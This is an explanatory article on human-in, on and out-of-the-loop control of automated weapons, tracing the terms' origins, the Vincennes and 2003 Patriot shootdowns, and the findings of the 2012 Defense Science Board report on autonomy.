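# Autonomy in defence systems: the 2012 Defense Science Board report and the distinction between humans in, on and out of the loop

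## What it means for a person to be in, on or out of the loop

Three phrases describe a person's role in an attack by an automated weapon. With a human in the loop, the weapon fires at a target only after a person approves that attack. With a human on the loop, the weapon selects its targets and fires by itself while a person watches and can stop it. With a human out of the loop, the weapon selects and fires, and nobody can approve or stop the attack. Engineers, officers, campaigners and legislators all use these phrases, though not always in the same sense.

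Much of the present argument about autonomy in weapons goes back to 2012. That July the Defense Science Board, a panel that advises the US Secretary of Defense, reported on the role of autonomy in the Pentagon's systems, armed or unarmed. In November the Pentagon issued its first directive on autonomy in weapons, and the campaigning organisation Human Rights Watch sorted weapons by whether a person is in, on or out of the loop. These three categories concern a weapon's use of force, a different subject from that of the Board's report, though writers often confuse the two.

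Scharre and Horowitz (2015), in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, define autonomy in its simplest form as a machine's ability to perform a task without human input. They complain that people use the word for several different ideas at once: the machine's relationship to the person controlling it, the complexity of the machine, and the kind of task it performs. The loop phrases describe only the relationship to the person, so a weapon with a human out of the loop need not be complex, or even electronic. A land mine and a toaster, for example, both work by very simple switches, and both have a human out of the loop once someone has activated them. They differ in the task they perform.

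### The steps of an engagement

An engagement is an attack on a particular target, together with the steps that lead up to it. CNAS (2021), the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, describes it as a sequence of actions that ends with the attack, which soldiers call a "detect-to-engage" sequence or "kill chain". Lists of the steps vary in length. For a ship defending itself against a missile, seven will do:

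1. Detect: a radar or another sensor picks up an object.
2. Track: a computer joins successive detections into a path, which gives the object's speed and heading.
3. Identify: a person or a program works out what the object is, for instance a missile, an airliner or a friendly fighter.
4. Select: one of the objects becomes the target.
5. Decide: a person or a program settles whether to use force against the target, and when.
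6. Fire: the weapon launches and, if it is a guided weapon, steers itself to the target.
7. Assess: a person or a sensor checks whether the attack worked and whether another shot is necessary.

A person can carry out any of these steps. The pilot of a remotely controlled drone selects the target and fires at it from far away. At the other extreme, a crew may switch a system on and leave every step to it. Most real arrangements have long fallen in between. Scharre and Horowitz list cueing, prioritising targets, timing the shot, homing and detonation among the tasks that existing weapons automate.

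The loop categories depend on a person's role in steps 4 to 6, the selection of a target and the use of force against it. A person who plays no part in detection or tracking is still in the loop if the weapon cannot fire without that person's approval. The earlier steps still matter because they supply the information the person uses to decide. If a program labels an airliner as a missile at step 3, the operator at step 5 believes they are deciding whether to shoot down a missile.

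### What happens if the person does nothing

The easiest way to tell the categories apart is to consider what would happen if the operator fainted. With a human in the loop, the weapon would not fire. With a human on or out of the loop it would, but only an operator on the loop could have stopped it if conscious.

An article in The Conversation illustrates the difference with three weapons. The Patriot anti-missile system, in the mode the article describes, has a human in the loop because it can select a target but holds fire until someone presses a button to confirm. The Phalanx, a gun that defends ships at close range, has a human on the loop when it offers an abort button and fires if nobody presses it. A mine has neither button, so the human is out of the loop. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), written for the US Congress, matches the phrases to Pentagon terms.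 Weapons with a human in the loop are "semi-autonomous", those with a human on the loop are "human-supervised", and those with a human out of the loop have "full autonomy".

Being "in" the loop and being "on" it are more alike than they sound, because both give a person the final say, provided the person uses it. The difference is what the weapon does if the person does nothing, which matters most when something goes wrong. If the radio link between weapon and operator fails, a weapon that needs approval will not fire, but one that acts unless vetoed will carry on, leaving its operator effectively out of the loop until the link returns, unless its designers programmed it to stop when it loses contact.

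### An illustrative case: twelve seconds to decide

Time can do what a broken link does. The numbers in this example are invented, to make the arithmetic easy. A missile flying at 600 metres a second comes into a ship's radar view at a distance of 18 kilometres, so it will arrive in 30 seconds. The ship's defence must fire at least 10 seconds before impact, which means no later than second 20, when the missile is 6 kilometres away. Tracking takes up the first 8 seconds. That leaves 12 seconds for a decision:

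30 − 10 − 8 = 12

Suppose the operator needs 15 seconds to check the track and decide. The decision comes at second 23, three seconds too late. If the weapon needs approval, it has not fired, and the missile hits the ship. A weapon that fires unless vetoed will already have fired, even if the operator was about to veto. This can protect the ship from a missile, but it can also bring down a friendly aircraft.

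| Position of the operator, who needs 15 seconds | The object is a missile | The object is a friendly aircraft |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | No shot; the missile hits the ship | No shot; the aircraft flies on |
| On the loop | The defence fires in time | The defence fires at the aircraft |
| Out of the loop | The defence fires in time | The defence fires at the aircraft |

The bottom two rows are identical, so supervision makes no difference to the outcome for this operator in this example. The example also gives the supervisor as much time as possible, because it assumes that the weapon waits until the last possible moment to fire. If the weapon fires as soon as it has a track, at second 8, the supervisor has no time to veto.

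Small changes in circumstances alter the result. Detection at 19.8 kilometres instead of 18 would give the operator exactly the 15 seconds required. A missile flying at 900 metres a second would leave 2 seconds, and two missiles arriving together would leave 12 seconds for both. The same crew can therefore have real supervision of the same weapon in one attack and none in the next, although "on the loop" describes both cases. Short warning is also why armed forces accept the arrangement. Scharre and Horowitz found that countries use supervised modes to defend bases and vehicles against attacks that arrive too fast for a person to respond to each one.

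### Where the words came from

The loop was originally an engineer's control loop, in which a system repeatedly measures the result of what it is doing, compares it with the aim and corrects the difference. A gunner who turns a wheel to keep a sight on a moving aircraft is one part of such a loop. Anderson and Fort (2022), in *Human Where?*, traced "human in the loop" to work on missile fire control in the 1950s, and the earliest printed use they found is in a US Naval Research Laboratory report of 1958. The engineers thought of the operator as a component that was hard to model mathematically, because people change their behaviour to suit the task. The phrase had little to do with responsibility. Two of the engineers, Birmingham and Taylor, wrote in 1954 that the behaviour required of the operator should ideally be "no more complex than that of a simple amplifier".

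"Man out of the loop" was in print by 1963, when Joseph Shea, a manager of the Apollo programme, described it as one of several catch phrases already in circulation. A 1965 review of artificial intelligence for NASA, cited in DiNapoli's *The End of the Loop* (2026), divided control systems into only two categories, those with a human in the loop and those without. The earliest use of "on the loop" that Anderson and Fort could find is in a 2000 paper about devices that let people feel virtual museum objects, where the phrase was unrelated to supervising a machine.

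The idea of a person who watches and steps in is older than the phrase, and comes from research on supervisory control. Under supervisory control, a machine with its own sensors and computer acts by itself for short periods in restricted conditions, while a person monitors it from a distance and occasionally takes over or gives it new instructions. For example, an operator might set a mechanical arm to unscrew a nut, then watch it work. Sheridan and Verplank (1978) studied this kind of control for remotely operated vehicles on the seabed at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology. Their report, *Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators*, contains a scale of ten levels that later writers on automation repeatedly copied.

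At the bottom of the scale the person does the whole job. Over the next few levels the computer offers options and then recommends one. At level 5 it selects an action and carries it out if the person approves. At level 6 it selects an action and informs the person in plenty of time to stop it. From level 7 up the computer simply acts, and the levels differ mainly in how much it tells the person afterwards. The step from 5 to 6 is the step from in the loop to on the loop. But level 6 has a condition attached, "plenty of time", which the shorter phrase lost. The weapon in the twelve-second example would not qualify for it. (The Board turned against scales of this kind in 2012, for reasons of its own.)

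The U.S. Air Force's *United States Air Force Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* (2009), a long-range plan for drones, linked the phrase to the research on supervisory control. Its assumptions included that robust command and control would make possible "supervisory control ('man on the loop')". This was two years before the earliest use in the monitoring sense that Anderson and Fort record. The planners predicted that people would increasingly be on the loop instead of in it, "monitoring the execution of certain decisions" and able to override the system at any moment. They said that political and military leaders would have to settle the legal and ethical questions before machines could make lethal decisions.

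The US Air Force's *Unmanned Aircraft Systems Flight Plan 2009-2047* uses "loop" to mean the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), a model of how a fighter makes decisions. The Air Force wanted to complete this cycle faster than an enemy could, and expected technology to cut it to microseconds or nanoseconds by 2047. That is hard to reconcile with the promise of a human override, because nobody can veto an act that is over in a microsecond. At such speeds, a supervisor could only set limits beforehand or cancel actions that had not yet happened.

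### Which loop?

Whether a person is in the loop of a weapon depends on what the loop includes. The usual example is the AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile that entered service in 1991. Providence's *How Much Human Oversight of Autonomous Weapons Is Necessary* (2024) describes its use in detail. A pilot finds an aircraft on the fighter's radar, establishes that it is hostile and releases the missile. The missile then flies on its own to a set volume of space, switches on its radar, picks up the aircraft and calculates how to intercept it. The pilot is out of the loop if the loop is the steering of the missile, but in it if the loop includes choosing the target and deciding to launch.

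The AMRAAM can reasonably be said to have a human in the loop, because the pilot chooses the target and approves the use of force, and the missile is not launched unless the pilot acts. The Congressional Research Service accordingly counts "fire and forget" missiles, which guide themselves to a target that a person has identified, as weapons with a human in the loop. This reasoning depends on the missile finding the same aircraft that the pilot picked. The larger the volume the missile searches, and the more aircraft in that volume, the less the pilot's approval determines which aircraft the missile hits.

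Writers disagree about which term applies when there is a long gap between a person's order and the weapon firing. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, gives the example of the drones that the US Air Force is developing to fly alongside crewed fighters. An Air Force secretary has compared the pilot's role to calling plays in football. DiNapoli is tempted to say that this puts the pilot on the loop, but notes that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former head of NATO, regards a person who only gives the initial order as out of it. The article in The Conversation also distinguishes the firing loop from a "policy loop", in which someone writes the rules for what the weapon may attack. People who lay mines are in the policy loop but out of the firing loop.

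Definitions of "in the loop" also differ in how much they require of the person. *What does having a person "in the loop" actually mean?*, a training card produced with the British defence ministry's research laboratory, gives the example of a pilot who explicitly authorises each stage. Anderson and Fort report that in 2019 an expert group of the European Commission required only that a person be able to intervene in every decision cycle, which is nearer to what soldiers mean by "on". According to Axios' *Bipartisan lawmakers push human oversight of AI weapons* (2026), a bipartisan bill introduced in the US Congress in July 2026 would accept "human oversight, approval, or a human-in-the-loop" for lethal uses of autonomous weapons, and would exempt missile defence, where there is the least time to act.

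DiNapoli would drop the term "loop" altogether, partly because it sets no minimum for the quality of a person's involvement. This objection applies even when everyone agrees on which loop they mean. For example, the operator who needed 15 seconds could also have pressed the approve button at second 20 without finishing the checks, and the defence would have fired in time with a human in the loop.

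## Supervised weapons before 2012: Phalanx, Aegis, Patriot and Predator

For more than thirty years before the Defense Science Board reported in July 2012, American warships had carried a gun that could select targets automatically. The Phalanx is a rapid-fire 20-millimetre gun with its own radar, and a ship uses it against missiles that have got past its other defences. According to GulfLINK, a US military website, the Navy tested the gun at sea in 1977 and production began in 1978.

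In the Phalanx's automatic mode, a human is on the loop while the computer picks the target, fires, and assesses whether the target has been destroyed. In manual mode, the computer identifies a threat and recommends firing, but the operator has to fire the gun. Whether the human is in or on the loop therefore depends on the mode, which the crew chooses and can change.

Aegis is a much larger system that joins a warship's long-range radar, computers, displays and missiles. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024), a study of software in military accidents, notes that Aegis could run with a high degree of automation from tracking a target to firing a missile. Crews control part of this automation through rules they enter beforehand, which the Navy calls doctrine. On the cruiser USS Vincennes in July 1988, one rule queried the identity of aircraft every minute. Another would label an unidentified aircraft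 "assumed enemy" if it flew above 55,000 feet at more than 1,150 knots, and others would alert the crew to approaching aircraft. Firing still took several people. The captain turned a key, one operator ordered the engagement and chose the missile, and another pressed the button that authorised firing.

### The Vincennes, 1988

On the morning of 3 July 1988, the Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off for Dubai with 290 people on board. It left from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Rear Admiral William Fogarty reconstructed the next seven minutes from the ship's data tapes and the crew's testimony, in the US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight 655* (1988).

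The ship's radar picked up the Airbus at 47 nautical miles. Local orders required crews to treat every aircraft coming out of Iran as "unknown assumed enemy", and an operator gave the Airbus that label. About three minutes later, the sailor responsible for identification announced an F-14, a fighter that Iran had recently moved to Bandar Abbas. The evidence was a single military code received by the ship's "identification friend or foe" equipment, which sends a radio query to an aircraft and reads the code that comes back. The code probably did not come from the Airbus. The equipment listened for replies from one distance at a time, and the sailor had left it set to the airport for almost 90 seconds while the airliner flew on, so a military aircraft on the ground could have answered.

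The crew radioed repeated warnings and got no reply. Fogarty thought the airliner's pilot was probably not listening to the emergency frequency because he was busy with the climb and with two air traffic controllers. One officer jumped up and suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, and the captain, Will Rogers, raised a hand in acknowledgement. Rogers had planned to fire at 20 miles but held off because the aircraft was not emitting the radar signals that would have confirmed it was a fighter. At about 15 miles, an operator began to report that the aircraft was losing altitude. Rogers turned the firing key 20 to 30 seconds later. Two missiles hit the Airbus 8 miles from the ship, killing everyone on board.

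The ship's computers held accurate data throughout:

| | What the crew reported | What Aegis recorded |
|---|---|---|
| Altitude near the time of firing | 7,800 feet, descending | Above 12,000 feet, climbing |
| Speed | 445 knots | About 380 knots |
| Identification code | A military code that Iranian F-14s had used | Only a code that civil aircraft also use |
| Path | Turning to attack | A steady course inside a civil air corridor |

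The Pentagon's first public account repeated several of these errors, as the Los Angeles Times showed in *Initial Information on Iran Airbus Crash Found Critically Inaccurate*.

Several humans were in the loop by any definition. Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and 40 seconds after learning of the aircraft. The gunboats and a jammed gun took up much of that time, so Rogers relied on an officer who advised on air threats. This officer had the correct altitude on a console within easy view but did not check it, later explaining that the reports had come from reliable people. The large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time. The crew also had trouble with the buttons. One operator asked for a targeting radar more than twenty times while a less experienced officer struggled to complete the authorisation.

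Fogarty attributed the errors largely to stress. The crew expected an attack and may have unconsciously distorted what they saw to fit that expectation, which the investigators called "scenario fulfillment". The US Department of Defense found no negligence on the ship and judged that Aegis had worked as designed. The investigators added that Rogers might not have fired if Aegis had been his only source of information.

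Ding puts more of the blame on the design. In the 1970s Matt Jaffe, an engineer at the contractor RCA who had served on ships with Aegis's forerunners, argued for a display that showed whether an aircraft was climbing or descending. Aegis entered service without one, so operators had to compare successive altitudes in their heads or on a scratch pad. Admiral William Crowe, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, recommended looking into such an indicator after the shootdown.

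Ding also describes a possible mix-up over track numbers. Aegis first numbered the Airbus 4474, then switched to 4131, the number another American ship was using for it. The number 4474 then passed to a US Navy aircraft far away, so a crew member who asked about 4474 could have received that aircraft's data. Fogarty had ruled out confusion between two aircraft both numbered 4131, but this explanation requires only that someone kept using the old number. It remains a theory, though the timeline shows that an operator called up 4474 for five seconds, when its listed speed was 448 knots, close to the wrong speed in the crew's reports.

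A machine acting alone might also have shot down the airliner. Aegis could not tell what type of aircraft it was tracking, and people had written the rule that anything from Iran was to be assumed an enemy. Crowe thought the crew would probably have fired even without the F-14 label. Still, the captain was in the loop only for the decision to fire and depended on other people for the identification, the step that failed.

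### Patriot, 2003

The US Army's Patriot system fires missiles at aircraft and at other missiles. In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) drew on more than 35 years of work as a psychologist with Army air defence. Patriot's semi-automatic mode keeps a human in the loop, while its automatic mode puts the human on the loop. In either mode, the operator can abort the missile in flight.

Patriot's automatic mode came from Safeguard, an earlier system for shooting down nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works at lower altitudes, where it is much easier to mistake one object for another. Hawley calls the automatic mode "brittle", meaning it could not reliably handle unusual or ambiguous situations, and the Army advised against using it when it fielded Patriot in 1984.

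The Gulf War of 1991 changed the Army's mind. Crews switched Patriot to automatic mode to keep up with Iraqi Scud ballistic missiles. The Army left the war with great confidence in the system, even though, as Ding recounts, a timing fault in its software had let through a Scud that killed 28 American soldiers in their barracks. Hawley warned in an unpublished 1992 paper about relying on the automatic mode. The Army then cut training and staffed its crews with less experienced soldiers.

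The first shootdown came early in the invasion of Iraq, on the night of 22 March 2003. A British Tornado was descending towards an air base in Kuwait when a Patriot crew saw it displayed as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radar, heading straight for them. According to *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (British Ministry of Defence, 2004), the Tornado's descent met Patriot's criteria for such missiles. Patriot's programmers had made these criteria very broad by basing them on anti-radiation missiles from around the world, when they could have used the narrower threat from Iraq.

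The battery queried the aircraft's identity and got no answer. The Tornado's identification equipment had a fault, most likely a power failure, that the aircrew did not know about. The battery also lacked the codes for a second, unencrypted type of query. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so it could reach its headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The battery's crew therefore had a poor picture of what else was in the sky.

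The crew had about one minute to decide. Their training had taught them to react quickly, fire early and trust the system, but had included little on recognising false alarms. They fired, killing the pilot and the navigator. The Ministry of Defence's *Operations in Iraq* names them as Flight Lieutenants Kevin Main and David Williams respectively. The inquiry concluded that if the crew had waited, the computer would probably have reclassified the aircraft as its path changed.

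The ministry said the crew launched the missile, which suggests a human in the loop, but it did not specify the mode. The mode may have made little difference, because the crew had almost no information except the computer's label and the missing reply.

Patriot's operating mode was a major factor in the second shootdown. By Hawley's account, commanders now wanted another look at each target before Patriot fired. Batteries therefore kept the system in automatic mode but put their launchers on standby. On 2 April the display showed a ballistic missile that did not exist. Ding explains that Patriot radars standing close together and following the same aircraft could produce such "ghost tracks". The officer directing the batteries ordered them to bring their launchers to ready, intending only to prepare. But in automatic mode a ready launcher fires at its target, and one launched an interceptor.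 While searching for the ballistic missile, the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18. It killed the pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, who according to The Register (2004) was returning to the aircraft carrier Kitty Hawk.

The standby arrangement had in effect put a person back in the loop, since nothing could fire until someone readied a launcher. The order to make ready removed that safeguard, though the officer did not realise it. An Army board recommended a reprimand for the officer, saying there had been enough evidence to abort the missile after launch. Hawley thought this was hindsight, because the crews in both cases had done what the Army trained them to do. The Air Force afterwards stopped Patriot units from firing without its specific permission, even in self-defence. In practice, getting permission was often too slow against ballistic missiles.

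### What the Patriot reviews found

A task force of the Defense Science Board (2005), separate from the one that studied autonomy in 2012, reviewed Patriot's performance in the war. It considered the missile defence a substantial success because Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and none did any damage. In the same month the coalition flew 41,000 aircraft sorties, more than 4,000 for each enemy missile.

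A ratio like that makes even rare mistakes dangerous. If Patriot had mistaken one flight in 4,000 for a missile, to use an invented rate, it would have produced about ten false alarms during the war, against nine real missiles. A crew would have been wrong to trust a missile warning without checking it, even though the system identified 3,999 of every 4,000 flights correctly.

The task force identified three shortfalls. The main identification equipment had performed very poorly, as it had in many exercises before the war. The air defence systems did not share enough information, so a battery could be "very much alone". Patriot's operation was largely automatic and its crews had learned to trust the software, which suited a heavy missile attack better than airspace with many friendly aircraft. The Defense Science Board recommended changing the software, displays and training to give operators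 more involvement and control.

Hawley, whose laboratory carried out its own study for the Army, doubted that human control would mean much without expertise. An Army general had asked in an email how to keep a crew vigilant through "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answered that people are very poor at this kind of supervision. Automation had taken over the routine work from which operators used to learn and left them the rare cases that need the most skill. The Army's training consisted largely of rote drills, and crews qualified by following procedures correctly. Hawley concluded that an automated system with a badly trained crew is in effect fully automated, even if someone at the controls has the power to stop it.

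Hawley accepts that the Army improved matters after 2003 by adding oversight of firing decisions and teaching crews to question the computer's labels. But courses did not become much longer, soldiers still moved on before they had mastered the job, and mistakes like those of 2003 still occurred in tests when crews faced situations they had not practised.

Ding argues that better crews would have made little difference, because they had so little time and information with which to overrule the computer. Testers had already found that Patriot could mistake aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, and nobody had fixed it. Hawley agrees that development was part of the problem, since the Army and its contractors settled the design before soldiers could try it. For the Tornado, however, the British inquiry gives training more weight than Ding does. A crew that had learned to expect false alarms might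 have used more of the minute it had to decide, and a short delay would probably have saved the aircraft.

### Drones in Iraq and Afghanistan

The drones that the Pentagon sent to Iraq and Afghanistan raised almost the opposite problem, because people did much of the flying and watching that a computer might have taken over. The US Air Force began arming the Predator with missiles in 2001. A pilot and a sensor operator controlled it from a ground station over a satellite link. They found the target on its video and fired, so humans were in the loop for the use of force.

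The Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) traced many of the difficulties to the urgent demand for unmanned aircraft and ground robots. The Pentagon rushed most of them to the wars without adequate support, training or plans for using them. Troops improvised and often found uses that the engineers had not foreseen. Operators had a heavy mental workload, and some did not trust the machines to behave as intended. Unmanned aircraft still needed trained people on the ground, and the services were short of them. The drones had also operated mostly where no enemy air force could challenge them, so their success was little evidence of how they would perform under jamming or attack.

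Experience with Patriot had shown the danger of crews leaving too much to automation, while in drone operations people were doing work that existing software could do. The Pentagon asked the Board to look for ways to use autonomy more aggressively in military missions and to anticipate the resulting vulnerabilities.

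## What the Defense Science Board found in 2012

The Pentagon does not have to follow the Defense Science Board's advice. According to a notice inside the cover of the 2012 report, its conclusions do not necessarily represent the Pentagon's official position. Robin Murphy, a roboticist at Texas A&M University, and James Shields of the Charles Stark Draper Laboratory led the twelve-member task force that wrote the report. They worked with university researchers, retired generals, a retired admiral and employees of three large defence contractors (Lockheed Martin, Northrop Grumman and BAE Systems).

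The Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics commissioned the study on 29 March 2010. The Under Secretary expected "unprecedented, perhaps unimagined, degrees of autonomy" to become possible, and worried that the Pentagon was holding unmanned systems back by operating them as if they had people on board. The Under Secretary asked the task force to judge which technologies were ready, look for missed opportunities in the services' plans and identify obstacles. The task force was also asked to consider staffing, training, testing, new vulnerabilities and what enemies might gain from autonomy.

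The Under Secretary wanted a plan for realising the "battlefield potential" of autonomy as quickly and efficiently as possible. In other words, the Pentagon had already decided that it wanted more autonomy and was asking how to get it. The request did not mention the laws of war or whether a machine should ever decide to use force.

The task force finished gathering information in October 2011, so the report describes the technology as of that year. Murphy and Shields submitted the report on 11 June 2012. The Board endorsed all the findings and forwarded the report on 19 July.

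### Why the Pentagon used so little autonomy

The Board defined autonomy as a capability that lets a particular action of a system be automatic or, within programmed limits, "self-governing". The definition covers any task that people delegate to a machine, such as planning a route, analysing images or working around a fault. One appendix includes military working dogs among autonomous ground systems. Given this broad definition, most of the report is about moving vehicles and handling data, and very little is about firing weapons.

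The number of unmanned aircraft in the field had grown from 54 in 2001 to nearly 8,000 in 2011, but people still did much of the work. The Board listed several proven functions that many of these systems lacked or did not fully use: automatic take-off and landing, navigation between preset points, route planning, and automatic return to base after losing contact. Small drones often needed two soldiers, one to fly the aircraft and one to watch the video. With existing software, a soldier could tell the drone to search an area for a certain kind of object, then wait for an alert. The Board thought one person could then look after several drones part-time, and that a laptop of the day had enough computing power for the job.

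Intelligence analysts were also in short supply. Each round-the-clock drone patrol needed 19 of them, and the Board expected new wide-area cameras to raise this to as many as 2,000. The Air Force was flying about 57 patrols at the time. If all of them had carried such cameras, the number of analysts needed would have risen from about 1,100 to as many as 114,000.

The Board blamed poor design, uncoordinated research and hasty deployment. Designers had automated parts of a system without working out how this would change the operator's job. The resulting systems were often brittle, like Patriot's automatic mode, and the services added staff to compensate.

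Research money had gone mainly into getting vehicles to distant places, and less into software that would help them do something useful there. Programmes also tended to develop new sensors instead of improving the software that interprets sensor data. A ground robot could measure the distance to an object in its path, for example, but had trouble telling a bush from a rock. The Board pointed to Microsoft's Kinect, a gaming device that worked well with a rather noisy sensor because its makers had refined methods published decades earlier.

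Because of the rush to Iraq and Afghanistan, many troops first learned to use their unmanned systems in combat. Predator crews had no full simulator. The Air Force took ten months to train a Predator crew member, while the Army took three. The Board wanted the services to reconcile this difference.

All this contributed to a lack of trust. The Board thought that some military leaders misunderstood autonomy, imagining computers that make independent decisions and act without control. Operators and commanders also doubted that the systems would work as intended in every situation, and the Board's findings suggest they were often right. Displays frequently failed to show what a vehicle was doing and why. The Board also linked greater autonomy to new kinds of failure, including deaths from friendly fire, and cited Hawley's research on Patriot.

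Better information can correct a misconception, but distrust of a brittle system is reasonable until someone fixes it. The Patriot crews of 2003 had trusted their computer too much. The Board listed over-trust as a warning sign of bad design, but its training recommendations call only for techniques that "explicitly build trust".

### Software that the Pentagon did not own

Most of the unmanned systems in the Pentagon's inventory ran on software that belonged to the contractor who had built the vehicle. A service that wanted to improve the software had to go back to that contractor, which often caused delays. The Board traced the problem to a buying process designed for hardware. Officials checked a programme's progress against milestones for the vehicle and often treated the software as something they could add later. By then, the choice of sensors and processors might already have limited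 what the software could do.

The Board wanted the services to buy the autonomy software separately from the vehicle. The government would own the code and publish the interfaces, the rules by which programs exchange data, so that any company, laboratory or agency could improve it. The Board expected budgets to shrink and the services to keep their existing vehicles for a long time, and new software could add abilities to an old aircraft for less than the price of a new one. The Navy already had a control station that could operate several kinds of vehicle, and the Army was developing one for all its small drones.

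In a briefing on their findings, the Defense Science Board's *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems* (2012), Murphy and Shields applied this advice especially to the parts of a system that people use to control and supervise it. Otherwise the quality of supervision would depend on whatever display came with the vehicle. The task force supported the proposal even though it included three employees of large contractors, which might have lost business as a result. The Board thought buying the rights to existing software would probably pay off eventually, but didn't estimate the price.

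Troops had little freedom to improve their equipment either. A member of the task force who served in Afghanistan in 2009 interviewed soldiers who used robots to clear roads of bombs. Sergeants had ideas for modifying the robots but no permission to try them, and whoever had signed for a robot might have to pay if it broke.

### Testing software that can act in many ways

New weapons normally go through operational testing, trials under realistic conditions, before troops receive them. The Board found that no unmanned autonomous system had formally completed this step before reaching the field. The wars were the immediate reason, but the Board doubted the usual tests would have worked even with more time.

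Testers were used to checking requirements one by one. Suppose a drone must turn for home when its fuel falls below a certain level. Testers can simulate low fuel and see whether it turns. Now suppose that the drone also chooses its own route home, taking account of storms, other aircraft and enemy defences. There may be several acceptable routes, so testers have no single correct answer to compare with the result. They also have far more situations to cover. With only 20 conditions, each either present or absent, the number of combinations is

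2²⁰ = 1,048,576

Trying them all would take about 120 years at one test an hour, day and night. Those tests would cover only one decision, and each decision the drone makes on a real flight changes the situation for the next one.

The Board described such software as non-deterministic. Strictly, the term means that the same input can produce different outputs, so a system could pass a test one day and fail it the next. The Board used the term more loosely, to include software whose responses nobody can list in advance because its surroundings keep changing. It expected machine learning to make testing even harder.

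Safety rules on test ranges added to the difficulty. Staff planned a vehicle's path beforehand and often stopped the test if it strayed, so they could stop a test because an autonomous drone had found a better route. In many cases, stopping the test damaged or destroyed the vehicle.

The Board proposed judging a system by whether it achieves its mission goals, while leaving it some freedom in how it does so. Testers would use computer models to predict what the system might do and how uncertain that prediction was. Tests would involve the system's future users, including higher-level commanders, and would measure whether they trusted it. An appendix adds the option of having a simple program monitor the complex one and switch to a basic backup if something goes outside safe limits. Testers could check the backup thoroughly by traditional methods.

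In his 2010 study *Technology Horizons*, the Air Force's chief scientist had called for ways to establish "certifiable trust" in systems with a nearly infinite number of possible states. The Board preferred continual real-world trials to formal proof, because it thought unnoticed assumptions might cause more trouble than anything the proof covered. The trials it favoured were like the driverless vehicle contests run by DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, where teams had failed on a desert course, later completed one, and then moved on to urban driving.

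Trials of this kind are good at exposing common faults, but rare ones can easily escape them. The Board conceded in an appendix that statistical tests do not provide enough assurance, and a calculation shows how demanding they can be. Take the invented error rate from the Patriot example, one flight in 4,000 mistaken for a missile. To be 95% confident that a system makes fewer errors than that, testers would need about 12,000 trials in a row without a single mistake, because

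(1 − 1/4,000)^12,000 ≈ 0.05

Even then, the result would apply only to conditions like those in the trials, and testers might have to start again after a change to the software.

### The warning about enemy drones

More than 50 countries had bought surveillance drones by 2012, and university students around the world were building intelligent robots as class projects. Yet the Board found little evidence that the Pentagon was planning for enemies who used drones or autonomy against American forces. It said such use could be the next "knowable" surprise, meaning one that could be foreseen.

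China worried the Board most. Every major manufacturer for the Chinese military now had a research centre for unmanned systems, and the Board considered the military implications "alarming". It also admitted that there was almost no reliable information on how many drones China was making, and that any assessment would be speculative. The evidence included photographs, models at air shows and a Japanese patrol aircraft's sighting of a drone near a Chinese fleet.

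The Board did not think drones would make an attack by a major power on the continental United States much more likely to succeed in the near future, because the attacker would have few places to launch them from. It was more concerned about a war near the enemy's own territory, where drones in the air and at sea could find American aircraft carriers and help target them. Vehicles with more autonomy on board would keep working even if the Americans jammed their radio links.

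Weaker enemies might gain even more. They could make small drones as fast as American forces could shoot them down, and at lower cost, since the United States had few defences against them apart from fighters and expensive missiles. Unarmed drones could also cause trouble, and the Board compared a swarm of them flying at random to "a flock of geese at the end of a commercial runway". Someone might also build drones inside the United States and fly them over military bases. The Board expected this to do little military damage but thought the public alarm could rival that after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

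American drones had weaknesses of their own. None of the aircraft carried countermeasures, and many depended on satellite links that an enemy could jam. An enemy could also deny access to the links without attacking them, by outbidding the Pentagon for commercial satellite capacity. On the ground, a cement block in front of a drainage pipe was often enough to keep out an expensive bomb-disposal robot.

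More autonomy would help when an aircraft loses its radio link, since the aircraft could continue or return by itself. Autonomy would not stop a cyberattack, which the Board considered a serious threat but said it lacked the resources to examine thoroughly. The Board also warned against assuming that the best answer to an advanced enemy drone was a more advanced American one.

### What the Board recommended, and to whom

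The Board addressed most of its advice to particular offices:

| Office | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| The Pentagon as a whole | Stop trying to define levels of autonomy and adopt a framework for dividing work between people and computers; recruit and keep experts in software and artificial intelligence |
| Assistant Secretary of Defense for Research and Engineering, with the services | Coordinate research, with realistic problems drawn from operators' experience |
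| Under Secretary of Defense for Acquisition, Technology and Logistics | Develop tests suited to autonomy; develop autonomy software separately from vehicles and own it; make designers address how people and machines share decisions |
| Joint Staff and the services | Use experience from the field to decide what future systems must do |
| Each military service | Start at least one open software project, preferably for an existing vehicle |
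| The services together | Teach officers about autonomy; put unmanned systems into war games and training; collect operators' feedback; develop tactics against enemy drones and set up teams to play the enemy |
| Defense Intelligence Agency and other intelligence agencies | Assess what potential enemies can do with autonomous systems and what they intend |

In their briefing for the Defense Science Board, Murphy and Shields also recommend that weapons programme managers check American systems for vulnerability to physical attack, jamming and hacking. None of the recommendations sets a rule for when a weapon may fire.

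### "Supervised at some level"

The Board wrote that "all autonomous systems are supervised by human operators at some level", to correct the idea that autonomous machines are out of control. It also said that no system is fully autonomous, just as no soldier, sailor, airman or Marine is.

The 2012 Defense Science Board report says that people give a machine its task, limit what it can do through its software and oversee it from somewhere. That description doesn't specify who the supervisor is, how much they know, or whether they could intervene in time. The Board described a style of teamwork in which a person hands over an entire mission and does other work until the vehicle returns. It also described a Navy research programme for large underwater vehicles meant to operate for more than 70 days without human interaction. If such a vehicle carried a weapon and chose its own targets, the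 person who planned the mission would have supervised it at some level but would be out of the loop when it fired.

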